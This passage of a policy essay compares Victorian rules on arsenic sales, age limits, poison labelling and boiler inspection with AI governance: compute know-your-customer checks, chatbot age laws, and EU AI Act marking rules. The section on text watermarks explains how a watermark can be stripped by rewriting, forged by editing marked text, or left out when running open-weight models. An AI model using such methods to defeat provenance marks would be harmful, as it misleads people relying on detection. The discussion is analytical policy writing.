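Checks could also start earlier, when a developer rents the computers needed to train a model. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government should require providers of advanced computing to verify their largest customers, keep records and report customers that seemed high-risk. The government could then order a provider to cut a customer off. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than restricting chip exports, because a provider can limit or stop its service at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take a chip back.

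This scheme is much more workable than screening everybody, because very few customers need enough computing to train a leading model and a provider could examine each one properly. But Egan and Heim accept that it would miss some models that malicious people develop or use. It would not apply to a developer that owned its machines, and a customer could stay under the limit by dividing the work among several providers, much as a poisoner could buy a little arsenic in each of several shops. The limit would also have to fall as training became more efficient, which would bring in more customers and bring back the problem of too many honest buyers.

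### Privacy and fairness

Victorian arsenic buyers left their name, address and reason for buying in a book that stayed in the shop. Anthropic has asked some users of its AI for more than this, including a photograph of a passport or similar document and a picture of their face. An outside service, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic may still have to disclose identity data in response to a valid legal demand. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the checks had made some users worry that Anthropic would store their data and use it for other purposes.

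The conversations may be more sensitive than the identity documents. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Security staff use these models to find unrepaired flaws, so the stored conversations would be very useful to a thief. Anthropic is developing an alternative that keeps the records on the customer's own systems, where a program checks them.

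Identity checks also affect some people more than others. Ministers limited the 1851 Act to arsenic partly because they thought they could keep arsenic from "the ignorant" but could not stop educated people from finding another poison. Bartrip infers that the Act mainly regulated working-class buyers. The AI schemes favour large organisations, which have security departments and can get the highest levels of access, over independent researchers. One reasonable argument for this is that a company has more to lose by breaking its promises. But independent researchers also find serious flaws, and Anthropic's rules keep them at the lowest level however good they are.

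### Models without a counter

All these checks work only if customers have to go to the provider, as buyers of arsenic had to go to the shop. Users of an open-weight model don't have to go to its developer, so the developer has no opportunity to ask for their names. Feldman and colleagues accept that open models bypass their scheme entirely, and conclude that developers should not release powerful biological tools in that form.

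Both companies that restricted their security models expected the restrictions to lose much of their value. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that open-weight models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available. In June Anthropic estimated that its rivals would have models as capable as Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. On that view, restricted access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The first partners found 10,000 flaws, so the extra time seems useful, provided that software companies make the repairs. Anthropic says repairs have become the slowest part of the work.

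Some dangerous uses of AI still require a purchase. A person who has designed a virus on a laptop needs the genetic material to make it, and usually orders this from a company that manufactures DNA. US government guidance of 2024 asks these companies to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences and to verify who is buying. Feldman and colleagues think this is not enough, because a buyer could order from a country with looser rules. But a DNA company, much like a Victorian druggist, has a physical product to hand over and can refuse to do so until it knows who the customer is. A computer attack needs no physical delivery, so checking buyers is likely to remain more useful against biological weapons than against hacking.

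## Age limits

The Arsenic Act of 1851 also banned sales to anyone who was not "of full Age", which then meant 21, so the seller had to judge how old his customer was. The local Acts for Manchester and Stockport already used that age limit for arsenic and, Bartrip notes, for prussic acid.

The register had no space for the buyer's age, and the fine for false answers covered only the questions the Act required sellers to ask, which did not include age. A 19-year-old who claimed to be 21 therefore committed no offence under the Act, but the shopkeeper who believed him did, because the Act made no exception for honest mistakes.

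### Children sent on errands

Parliament aimed most of the Act at murderers, but it also meant the age limit to prevent accidents. According to Hansard, Lord Carlisle told the Lords of several "deplorable accidents" when people sent young children and female servants to buy arsenic. A child carrying several packets home could easily confuse the arsenic with flour. In 1849 the magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon, which Bartrip reproduces, in which a child asks a chemist for laudanum and a pound and a half of arsenic for the rats, and the chemist asks if there is anything else.

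Carlisle's remedy was the men-only rule, which he gave up when women protested. The doctors and chemists wanted the same rule but would have let a man send a written order, which the seller would paste into his register. A maid could then presumably have collected a packet that a man had ordered. Many maids were in their teens, so even without the men-only rule, the age limit excluded a good number of the servants Carlisle had in mind.

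His argument rested on assumptions about class as well as sex. According to Hansard, he had told the Lords in an earlier debate that people in the classes where poisoning was common thought "arsenic" and "poison" meant the same thing. The rule treated a working woman sent to buy rat poison as a risk, whatever her age.

Most children who died from arsenic at home had probably not bought it themselves. Bartrip opens with a boy of twenty months who, in 1845, climbed up to a cupboard his mother had left open for a few seconds and ate mouse poison made of honey, flour and arsenic. In 1857 arsenic poisoned 340 children at an industrial school in Norwood, because staff had used it to remove scale from a boiler and then diluted the milk with the boiler's water.

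The age limit could have hindered only poisoners who were under 21 or needed a child to fetch the poison. Madeleine Smith was 21 when she bought her arsenic in 1857, so the limit did not apply to her. The Accrington druggist's fine is the only recorded penalty for breaking it.

### Gunpowder, spirits and beer

Parliament set age limits for several other products, with different ages and different tests of what the seller ought to have known.

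| Year | Product | Minimum age | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | Spirits drunk on the premises, in Dublin | 16, judged by appearance | 20 shillings, rising to £5 |
| 1851 | Arsenic | 21 | £20 |
| 1872 | Spirits drunk on the premises | 16, judged by appearance | 20 shillings, then 40 |
| 1875 | Gunpowder and fireworks | 13, judged by appearance | £5 |
| 1886 | Any alcohol drunk on the premises, outside Scotland | 13, if the seller knew | 20 shillings, then 40 |

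The *Explosives Act, 1875* forbade the sale of gunpowder to any child "apparently under the age of thirteen years". Other sections extended the gunpowder rules to other explosives, including fireworks. The word "apparently" meant that the shopkeeper only had to judge the child's age by looking. The rule lasted until the *Explosives (Age of Purchase &c.) Act 1976*, which raised the age to 16 and removed "apparently".

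Judging age by appearance could also wrongly rule out buyers who were old enough. J. H. A. Macdonald, a Scottish MP and lawyer, told the Commons in 1886 about a publican who had served a very small boy. The boy looked under 14, the Scottish limit, but the publican knew he was older. According to Hansard, Macdonald had decided there could be no conviction, though he was not sure he had followed the letter of the law.

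He was speaking in a debate on a bill to ban all sales of alcohol to children under 13 in England. Its sponsor, Charles Conybeare, cited a count of 7,019 children going in and out of 200 London public houses in about three hours one Saturday evening. Opponents mainly objected that many of these children were fetching their parents' supper beer. One MP called the bill "a slur on the working classes". Sir Joseph Pease, who had watched the pubs near Parliament, said that many well-dressed children came out with the beer within minutes. He thought girls over 13 might face greater temptation there.

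Parliament therefore still let children fetch beer to take home. The *Intoxicating Liquors (Sale to Children) Act 1886* punished only a publican who knowingly sold a child a drink to consume on the premises. An Act of 1901 required beer that children under 14 carried home to be corked and sealed, so that they could not sip it. Hansard (1903) records an MP's complaint that nobody had been prosecuted in Fulham, where children had been seen with unsealed beer. Five years later, the government was still waiting for the High Court to decide what "corked and sealed" meant (Hansard, 1908).

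### Children at machines

Age limits at work came earlier and were in some ways stricter. The Mines Act of 1842 required anyone in charge of the engine that lowered miners down a shaft to be at least 15. The Factory Act of 1844 let children work in textile mills from the age of eight, but only part-time until 13, and banned them from cleaning certain moving machinery. The Explosives Act kept anyone under 16 out of the most dangerous buildings in a gunpowder works unless an adult supervised them.

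The law set a minimum age for running a winding engine at a mine, but not for minding a factory boiler. Robert Baker described a twelve-year-old boiler minder who was too young to run a winding engine.

Inspectors also had to find out how old the children were. Civil registration of births in England began only in 1837, and parents who needed the wages had a reason to lie. Under the Factory Act of 1833, a surgeon certified that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. In 1837 the dentist Edwin Saunders addressed a pamphlet to Parliament arguing that teeth were a better guide to age than height. Estimating age from the body is therefore an old technique, and even then a mistake could put a child to work too early.

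### When an age limit can work

An age limit suited gunpowder well. The shopkeeper could see the buyer, the buyer got the dangerous product in a single sale, and a child who bought a firework was quite likely to be the one it burned. Arsenic met the first two conditions but not the third, because most people who misused it were adults and the children it killed had rarely bought it. For alcohol, the limit worked best in pubs, where the publican could see whether a child was drinking.

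AI chatbots meet none of the three conditions fully. The provider cannot see the user, a conversation may go on for months, and a child can use an account that a parent opened. The harm also extends to adults. In November 2025, families sued OpenAI over the suicides of four people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, and a law that protected only minors would have covered one of them.

There is still a good argument for treating children differently. They may find it harder to remember that a sympathetic chatbot is a program, and the law already limits what adults may sell them. Unlike a shopkeeper, a provider can also change how the product behaves for a child without refusing to serve them.

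### Laws on chatbots

From January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, S.B. 243, required every operator to tell users that they were talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. An operator that knew a user was a minor also had to remind them every three hours to take a break, and had to take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. An operator that never asked about age could avoid most of the extra duties for minors.

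Newsom signed a stricter law, S.B. 1119 or "Adam's Law", in September 2026. It requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of the new duties begin in July 2027. They include a risk assessment before release, independent audits, and default settings that turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to some general-purpose products too.

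The law accepts different evidence of age depending on how the user reaches the chatbot. On a phone, the operating system asks for an age when someone sets up the account, and passes the age bracket to the app. On a website, the operator must reasonably determine the user's age itself, and under the state's proposed rules it can't rely on the user's own statement. A child whose phone was set up with the wrong age could therefore pass the age check in the app but fail it on the website.

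New York went further in restricting chatbots. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bans twelve kinds of feature for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. The banned features include encouraging self-harm, simulating an emotional relationship, and "flattery or sycophancy". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. A chatbot for customer service or research is exempt only if it cannot answer questions on other subjects, so a general-purpose model would not qualify. The law takes effect in January 2027.

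US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a federal law, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires strong age checks for pornography, including pornography made by AI, but it was written mainly for social media and search, and only partly applied to private conversations with a chatbot. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age where this is likely to cause significant harm, but it sets no minimum age. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

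Regulators have also used older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the Replika companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because Luka had no effective way to keep out the children it said it excluded.

### How accurate is age estimation?

Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as the age they give, how long the account has existed and when they use it. An adult wrongly classed as a minor can correct this by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an identity-verification company.

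Programs that estimate age from a face are easier to test. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best ones were wrong by about three years on average and generally did worse on women's faces. The table shows roughly what an average error of 3.1 years would mean, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low.

| Real age | Result if the program must estimate 18 or over | Result if it must estimate 25 or over |
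|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10% admitted | 0.1% admitted |
| 16 | 30% admitted | 1% admitted |
| 20 | 30% refused | 90% refused |
| 30 | 0.1% refused | 10% refused |

Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 keeps out nearly all children, but most 20-year-olds then have to prove their age another way, usually with an identity document. Shops that sell alcohol make the same trade-off when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age.

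These figures do not show whether age checks prevent harm. The strictest chatbot laws have not yet taken effect, and S.B. 243 has been in force for less than a year. The nearest evidence comes from age checks for pornography. When Britain's checks began in July 2025, the company Proton reported that sign-ups for its virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,400%. Some of these users were probably adults who did not want to show their identity documents.

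### Privacy and the loss to young people

A druggist who judged a customer's age by sight collected no data that could be lost or sold. Online age checks collect information about adults in order to identify children. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity documents, which it had collected largely to settle disputes about age. New York's law tries to limit this risk by requiring companies to offer a method that does not need government identification and to delete the age data afterwards, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for documents, but a program must analyse how everybody uses the service.

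Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She argues that these measures cut children off from useful tools, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead. Teenagers could lose help with algebra, or answers to questions they are too embarrassed to ask a parent. The loss could be large, since a Pew survey in late 2025 found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots.

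Adam's Law may increase this loss without banning anyone. An operator that excludes minors avoids nearly all of the law's other duties, so excluding them may be the cheapest way to comply. In November 2025, Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. If the careful companies leave the market, some teenagers will move to careless ones or to open-weight models, where nobody checks their age.

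Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by applying protections to users of all ages. S.B. 243 requires a procedure for responding to talk of suicide whatever the user's age, so this requirement needs no age check and also covers adults. Age checks make more sense for features that are acceptable for adults but not for children, such as sexual role-play, where refusing a few adults by mistake does little harm.

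## Colouring and labelling

Registers and age limits applied to the person buying the poison, but many of those who died had not bought it. Parliament tried to protect them with two other rules. From 1851 sellers had to colour arsenic, so that people might notice it in their food. From 1868 they had to label every listed poison, so that anyone who picked up the bottle could see what it held. Rules on AI-generated text, pictures and sound now use versions of both.

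A bill of 1819 would have made sellers label poisons "Poison" and mix small quantities of arsenic with carbon, which is black. Bartrip quotes its preamble, which spoke of "dangerous and fatal" accidents when people took poisons in mistake for medicines. The apothecaries told the Commons that the bill would "embarrass the dispensing of medicines", and after its withdrawal the subject disappeared from public view for about twenty years. Colouring became law in 1851 and labelling in 1868.

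### Soot and indigo

Section 3 of the 1851 Act required at least one ounce of soot or half an ounce of indigo for each pound of arsenic. A two-ounce packet of arsenic for killing rats therefore contained at least an eighth of an ounce of soot or a sixteenth of an ounce of indigo, enough to stop the powder being mistaken for flour or sugar.

Colouring worked less well once the arsenic was in food. A lethal dose was about four and a half grains, which in coloured arsenic would have contained only about a quarter of a grain (18 milligrams) of soot. A careful person might see that in milk, but probably not in coffee or gravy. Some campaigners in the 1840s had wanted sellers to change the taste as well. A poisoner would have found that harder to hide, but it might also have stopped rats from eating the poison.

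A buyer could still get white arsenic if he said that colouring would spoil it for his purpose, bought at least ten pounds of it at a time and did not want it for agriculture. This exemption suited manufacturers, but farmers had to buy coloured arsenic for sheep dip, whatever the quantity. At Taylor's retail price, ten pounds cost between 13 and 27 shillings, more than a farm labourer earned in a week, so the minimum kept white arsenic out of most households that obeyed the law.

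Shopkeepers' own stock also stayed white, because the Act exempted wholesale deliveries. The cask of white arsenic in the druggist's garret at Bradford was therefore legal, but nobody would have mistaken it for gypsum if it had been coloured grey or blue. Colouring at the factory would have prevented that kind of accident and given officials fewer places to check, but manufacturers who used white arsenic would have needed a separate supply.

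Parliament instead relied on thousands of shopkeepers to do the mixing, and Taylor found that small shops were still selling arsenic uncoloured. He based this partly on the number of deaths from white arsenic. Some of that arsenic may have come from a factory or a druggist's stock, but his inference is reasonable because poor families were unlikely to buy ten pounds at a time.

Shopkeepers gained nothing by mixing soot into arsenic, and customers buying it to kill rats did not care what colour it was. The rule protected people who might later eat the arsenic by mistake, and they were not at the sale to complain. Patchy compliance could have made things worse, because a cook who had learned that arsenic was grey or blue had less reason to suspect a white powder. There is no record of whether this happened.

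### The word "Poison"

Sellers who broke the 1868 labelling rule faced a fine of up to £5 for a first offence and £10 after that. The text reprinted in The London Gazette also made shop owners liable for sales by their apprentices and servants.

The name of the substance and the word "Poison" warned whoever picked up the bottle. The seller's name and address helped a coroner find out where the poison had come from. Sellers did not have to enter opium sales in a register, so the label was often the only record of the sale.

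Wholesalers had to put the name of the substance and the word "Poison" on what they sold to shops, though they could leave out their address. The Act therefore required a label on a cask of arsenic sold to a druggist, but he broke no rule if he then tipped the arsenic into an unmarked bin. The storage rules that the Pharmaceutical Society's members voted down in 1870 and 1871 were meant to prevent this.

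Medicines were an exception. When a registered chemist made up a prescription containing a listed poison, the bottle needed his name and address but not the word "Poison". The word might have led patients to stop taking their medicine, and people might have stopped noticing it if it was on half the bottles in the house. The 1908 Act added a milder label, requiring shops to mark a further group of substances "Poisonous".

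A label also helped only if somebody could read it in time. Under the 1851 Act, sellers wrote "cannot write" beside the names of some buyers, and many of them presumably could not read a label either. The bill for hexagonal bottles that the Commons rejected in 1863 would have let people recognise a poison by touch, even in the dark.

The two measures prevented different deaths:

| Danger | Colouring | Label |
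|---|---|---|
| A cook mistakes arsenic for flour | Helps | Helps if the arsenic is still in its packet |
| A druggist's assistant opens the wrong cask | Helps only if the wholesaler coloured it | Helps if the cask still has its label |
| A murderer puts arsenic in someone's food | Helps if the victim notices | No help |
| A mother gives a baby too much laudanum | Not required for opium | Warns her, but gives no dose |
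| Arsenic gets into food without anyone knowing | No help | No help |

In 1900 thousands of beer drinkers, mostly in Lancashire and Staffordshire, fell ill because brewers had used sugar containing arsenic. The arsenic came from impure sulphuric acid used to refine the sugar, and nobody had knowingly sold any.

### Marks and labels in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build a mark into the text, pictures, sound and video that their systems produce, so that software can detect that AI made or altered them. The mark is the equivalent of colouring, because it is part of the product and travels with it. Providers must also make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

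The second group, "deployers", are businesses, public bodies and professionals who use AI in their work. They must label deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures, sound or video that could pass for real people or events. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools.

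The main weakness of the comparison with soot is that a cook could see the grey powder for herself, while the victim of a fake video has to suspect it first and then run it through a detector.

The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The date caused some confusion because a regulation known as the AI Omnibus had just postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, points out that the Omnibus did not change the substance of the transparency rules. The Omnibus did give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking what those systems produce. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

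The exceptions resemble the 1868 exception for dispensed medicine, because a responsible person takes the place of the warning. Text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, or if an editor has real control over it. The Commission says that checking the spelling does not count as review.

Another exception, for private use, is harder to defend. The Act does not count people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, so someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it. Such a duty would probably not stop a malicious person, just as the word "Poison" did not stop a murderer, but the exception means that the provider's hidden mark is often the only protection the Act offers against such a person.

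The word "Poison" was also more informative than "made with AI". It warned people that the contents could kill. An AI label gives only the origin, much as the seller's address did, and would be the same on an accurate weather summary and a forged speech. The AI Act reserves visible labels for content where deception matters most, which should make people less likely to ignore them.

### How providers mark their output

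The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in June 2026, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they are complying with the law. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news organisations, summarises the main requirements on its website. IPTC (2026) describes two kinds of mark that providers should use together:

- Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, stating that AI made or changed it. A digital signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record.
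- An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to the pixels of a picture or to the choice of words in a text.

Providers must also offer the public a free way to check for their marks. Fact-checkers now have to try each company's tool in turn, so the Code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. Some companies have begun to share a watermark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among Google's partners in this work.

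About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's list (2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, or Suno and Udio, two of the most popular music generators. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that their marks are good enough.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to be statistical because text has only its words in which to hide a pattern, while a picture has millions of pixels.

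A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and picks one, partly at random. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a design in which the program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. For example, it might favour "large" over "big" after "a", and the reverse after "the". Readers do not notice the change.

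Anyone with the key can work out which half was favoured at each step and count the favoured words. In ordinary writing, about half the words will be favoured by chance. The count for a passage of *n* words typically varies by about √*n*/2, so 200 words of ordinary writing would contain 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, the count will be about 140, far too high to be chance.

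The table shows the results of this calculation for shorter and edited passages. The last column gives the chance that a passage without a watermark would have at least as many favoured words.

| Passage | Favoured words | Chance without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unchanged | 140 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 20 words, unchanged | 14 | 1 in 17 |
| 200 words, second half rewritten | 120 | 1 in 350 |
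| 200 words, every second word replaced | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Replacing every second word destroys the watermark, because each division of the vocabulary depends on the previous word. A university that used a result of 1 in 350 as its cut-off would falsely accuse about 10 students for every 3,500 essays that honest students wrote. Watermarks are also weak in passages where the next word is almost certain, such as a quotation, because the program has few other words to choose from.

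A watermark can survive thorough rewriting. When the Maryland group asked people to paraphrase watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 words and pieces of words, on average, to find the watermark with confidence. An essay might be that long, but a fraudulent email or a fake product review usually would not be.

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark their text. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, not only in Europe, and users cannot turn it off. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports the company's warning that the mark may be undetectable if someone heavily rewrites the text, mixes it with other writing or uses only a short piece.

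The detector can also flag a person's own writing, because an article that Claude only proofread or translated may carry the watermark. The AI Act does not require marking for standard editing, such as correcting spelling, but the detector cannot measure how much of the work was the author's. Teachers and editors should therefore not treat a positive result as proof that a machine wrote the text.

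### Removing and forging marks

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, examined five methods: watermarks, metadata, marks built into a model's weights, logs of everything a model has written, and software that looks for signs of AI without relying on a mark. None met all the Act's requirements for effectiveness, robustness, reliability and compatibility.

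A watermark that survives editing is easy to misuse. Someone can take a harmless passage written by a company's model and change a few words to make it a threat or a libel, and the watermark will still appear to prove that the model wrote it. Signed metadata cannot be forged in this way, but it is easy to delete, and people also strip it by accident when they copy text from one program to another.

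Using both metadata and a watermark, as the Code requires, helps when a mark is lost by accident or a user is careless. But Puccetti points out that a forger can delete the metadata and then alter the watermarked text, so using both doesn't prevent forgery.

Open-weight models cause a larger problem because the program that runs the model adds the Maryland watermark, so people who run the model themselves can leave it out. Puccetti suggests that developers build the mark into the weights instead, and Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), another law firm's note, reports that the first draft of the Code included the same idea. The mark would then appear in the output of anyone who downloads a model and uses it unchanged, but further training might weaken or remove it.

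The provider of a hosted model marks its output, and the customer can't refuse the mark, so compliance is far easier to achieve than it was among Victorian grocers. But anyone who wants unmarked output can get it from an open-weight model, just as anyone who wanted white arsenic could buy it from a village shop.

### Deezer's labels

A company can label AI-generated work even when its producers do not. Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used software to identify fully AI-generated songs since January 2025. It labels these songs for listeners and leaves them out of its playlists and automatic recommendations.

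The software does not need a watermark. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) explains that it looks for tiny traces that music generators leave in the sound. People usually cannot hear these traces, which differ from one generator to another. Like the Marsh test for arsenic, and unlike colouring arsenic with soot, the software works without the producer's help. But it needs examples to learn from, and Michigan Public (2025), an American radio station, reported that it could at that time recognise songs from only certain generators. Deezer says the software has since improved at detecting songs from unfamiliar ones.

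The software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. In October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, up from about 30,000 in August 2025. On peak days, AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads. At those rates, the software would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than 10 human ones.

Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of plays. Most of these plays are fraudulent, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), which puts the share at up to 85% in 2025. Fraudsters upload large numbers of songs and use automated accounts to play them and collect royalties. Deezer does not pay for these plays. If the fraudulent share was still 85% in 2026, genuine listening to AI music made up less than half a percent of all plays.

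Deezer attributes the low figure to its exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations. This probably played a part, but the company has published no comparison with periods or listeners for which it did recommend them. Much of the music may never have had an audience, since Deezer's head of research described it to Michigan Public as essentially spam. Some listeners may also be avoiding it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate, which found that interest in AI music fell between May and November.

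The label alone probably accounts for less of the effect, because listeners see it only when they come across a song, but it gives them information that most can't get by listening. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% failed to distinguish two AI songs from a human one, and 80% wanted clear labels. Deezer has promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 that will let users remove AI music from their search results.

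Deezer also has a financial reason to do this that Victorian grocers lacked. Fraudulent plays take money from the royalties it shares among musicians, and since January 2026 it has sold its detection software to other companies. A social network that earns advertising revenue when people watch fake videos has much less reason to look for them, so a law that relied on platforms to check for marks would need to penalise those that did not.

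## Inspection and insurance of steam boilers

The poisons laws mostly regulated sales, but a steam boiler usually became dangerous years after it was sold, so the best safeguard was to keep inspecting it. In Britain, Parliament left this work to private associations and insurance companies until the start of the twentieth century. The boilers they inspected burst much less often than the rest, but in 1870 fewer than one boiler in five was inspected.

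### Why boilers burst

Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, reaching about 150°C in a boiler working at 60 pounds per square inch. If a plate tears, the pressure drops and some of the water turns to steam almost at once, which rips the hole wider and can throw the boiler across a street. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) compares the force stored in each cubic foot of this water to a pound of gunpowder.

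Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a Midlands insurance company, sorted 219 British boiler explosions by cause. They happened between June 1866 and June 1870 and killed 315 people. His papers also describe the warning signs.

| Cause | Explosions | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Worn, corroded or burnt plates | 89 | Thin or pitted metal, leaking seams, damp brickwork |
| Bad design, fittings or repairs | 69 | Weak internal tubes, missing supports, patches held on by bolts |
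| Low water, or scale and mud on the plates | 28 | Faulty water gauges, deposits inside the boiler |
| Excessive pressure | 25 | Overloaded or stuck safety valves, missing pressure gauges |
| Other or uncertain | 8 | |

Corrosion could make a boiler explode at its ordinary working pressure, even if nobody had been reckless that day, because it thinned the plates until they gave way. It often started with a small leak hidden beneath the brickwork around the boiler.

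Excessive pressure was usually deliberate. In one of Marten's cases, someone had fastened three bricks to the lever of a safety valve so that steam would build up overnight for a quick start in the morning. According to Hansard, the MP Thomas Burt told the Commons in the late 1870s about a weaving factory whose boiler had once burst at 60 pounds. He said the factory repaired it, added looms, put a large weight on the safety valve and ran the boiler at 80 to 90 pounds. He said the workers moved to the far end of the building when the engine started.

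Untrained minders made such accidents more likely, but they also took the blame for many they had not caused. People commonly assumed that the minder had let the water run low and then poured cold water onto red-hot plates. Marten reports that engineers had tried this more than once without causing an explosion.

To find corrosion, an inspector had to wait for the boiler to cool, climb inside it, and then crawl along the flues, the passages that carried hot gas around the outside. Many flues were too narrow for a man to enter. It was easier to fill the boiler with cold water and pump it above the working pressure. Marten thought this was a good test for new boilers but a poor one for old boilers, because some that engineers knew were dangerously corroded had passed at twice their working pressure.

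### The Manchester association and the insurers

William Fairbairn, who often gave evidence at inquests on boiler explosions, first suggested a system of inspection in 1851. He was then open to either local or national government running it, according to a quotation in Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*. By 1853 he thought manufacturers would prefer to control their own inspectors. He and his allies invited 635 steam users in and around Manchester to join an association, and 271 had joined when it formally began in January 1855.

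Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. They received regular visits from inspectors, a written report after each one, and advice on saving coal. Bartrip points out that the inspectors could only advise, and that the association accepted no responsibility if a boiler it had inspected burst. The association also refused to sell insurance, because its committee believed that insured owners would become careless.

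Many owners wanted insurance. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it. The association had charged 30 shillings for inspection alone. The association gave way in 1864 and began to guarantee the boilers it approved, later for £300 each. By 1865 the company insured more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz describes this competition in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*.

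The insurers' charges suggest that they had little financial reason to pay for inspection themselves. The figures later in this section roughly imply that inspection cut the chance of an explosion from 7 in 10,000 a year to 2 in 10,000. If a policy paid out £300, this would have saved the insurer 3 shillings a year in claims on each boiler. The insurer charged 17 shillings for the work, so the customer had to want the inspection enough to pay for it.

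Owners of large mills had good reason to want inspection. The explosion at Batley, shortly before the Act of 1882, did £3,000 worth of damage. On the same assumptions, inspecting a boiler that could do that much damage was worth 30 shillings a year to its owner. Inspection was worth less to the owner of a small workshop, and neither calculation includes the lives of workers and neighbours, for which owners rarely had to pay. Bartrip adds that some owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers with so little to lose did not always inspect.

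Insurers also had little power over their customers. Owners disliked stopping work for an internal examination, so the inspector often saw only the outside of the boiler. If he found it dangerous, his company could refuse to renew the policy, but the owner could keep using the boiler. The chairman of one company knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results.

Competition made insurers reluctant to press owners to make their boilers safer. In June 1895 eleven boilers blew up together at Redcar in Yorkshire and killed twelve men. An insurer had examined them and recommended changes, but did not press the owner to make them. In a later debate recorded by Hansard, the MP Charles Fenwick said this was obviously because the company was afraid of losing a customer. Another MP, Sir Fortescue Flannery, agreed that competition between insurers had sometimes made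 boilers less safe.

### Why the committee of 1870–71 rejected compulsory inspection

The select committee on boiler explosions was hardly neutral. Its nineteen members, listed in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 February 1871 vol 204 c692*, included H. B. Sheridan, the sponsor of two bills for compulsory inspection, and the chemist Lyon Playfair. But Bartrip finds that nine members represented Lancashire, where much of the inspection business was based, and at least eleven came from manufacturing or trade.

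Witnesses proposed four versions of compulsory inspection to the committee, run by central government, local government, district boards or approved private bodies. A fifth proposal kept inspection voluntary but made careless owners face prosecution or pay compensation. The committee preferred the fifth because it thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify compulsory inspection, and it feared that owners would feel less responsible if somebody else had approved their boilers.

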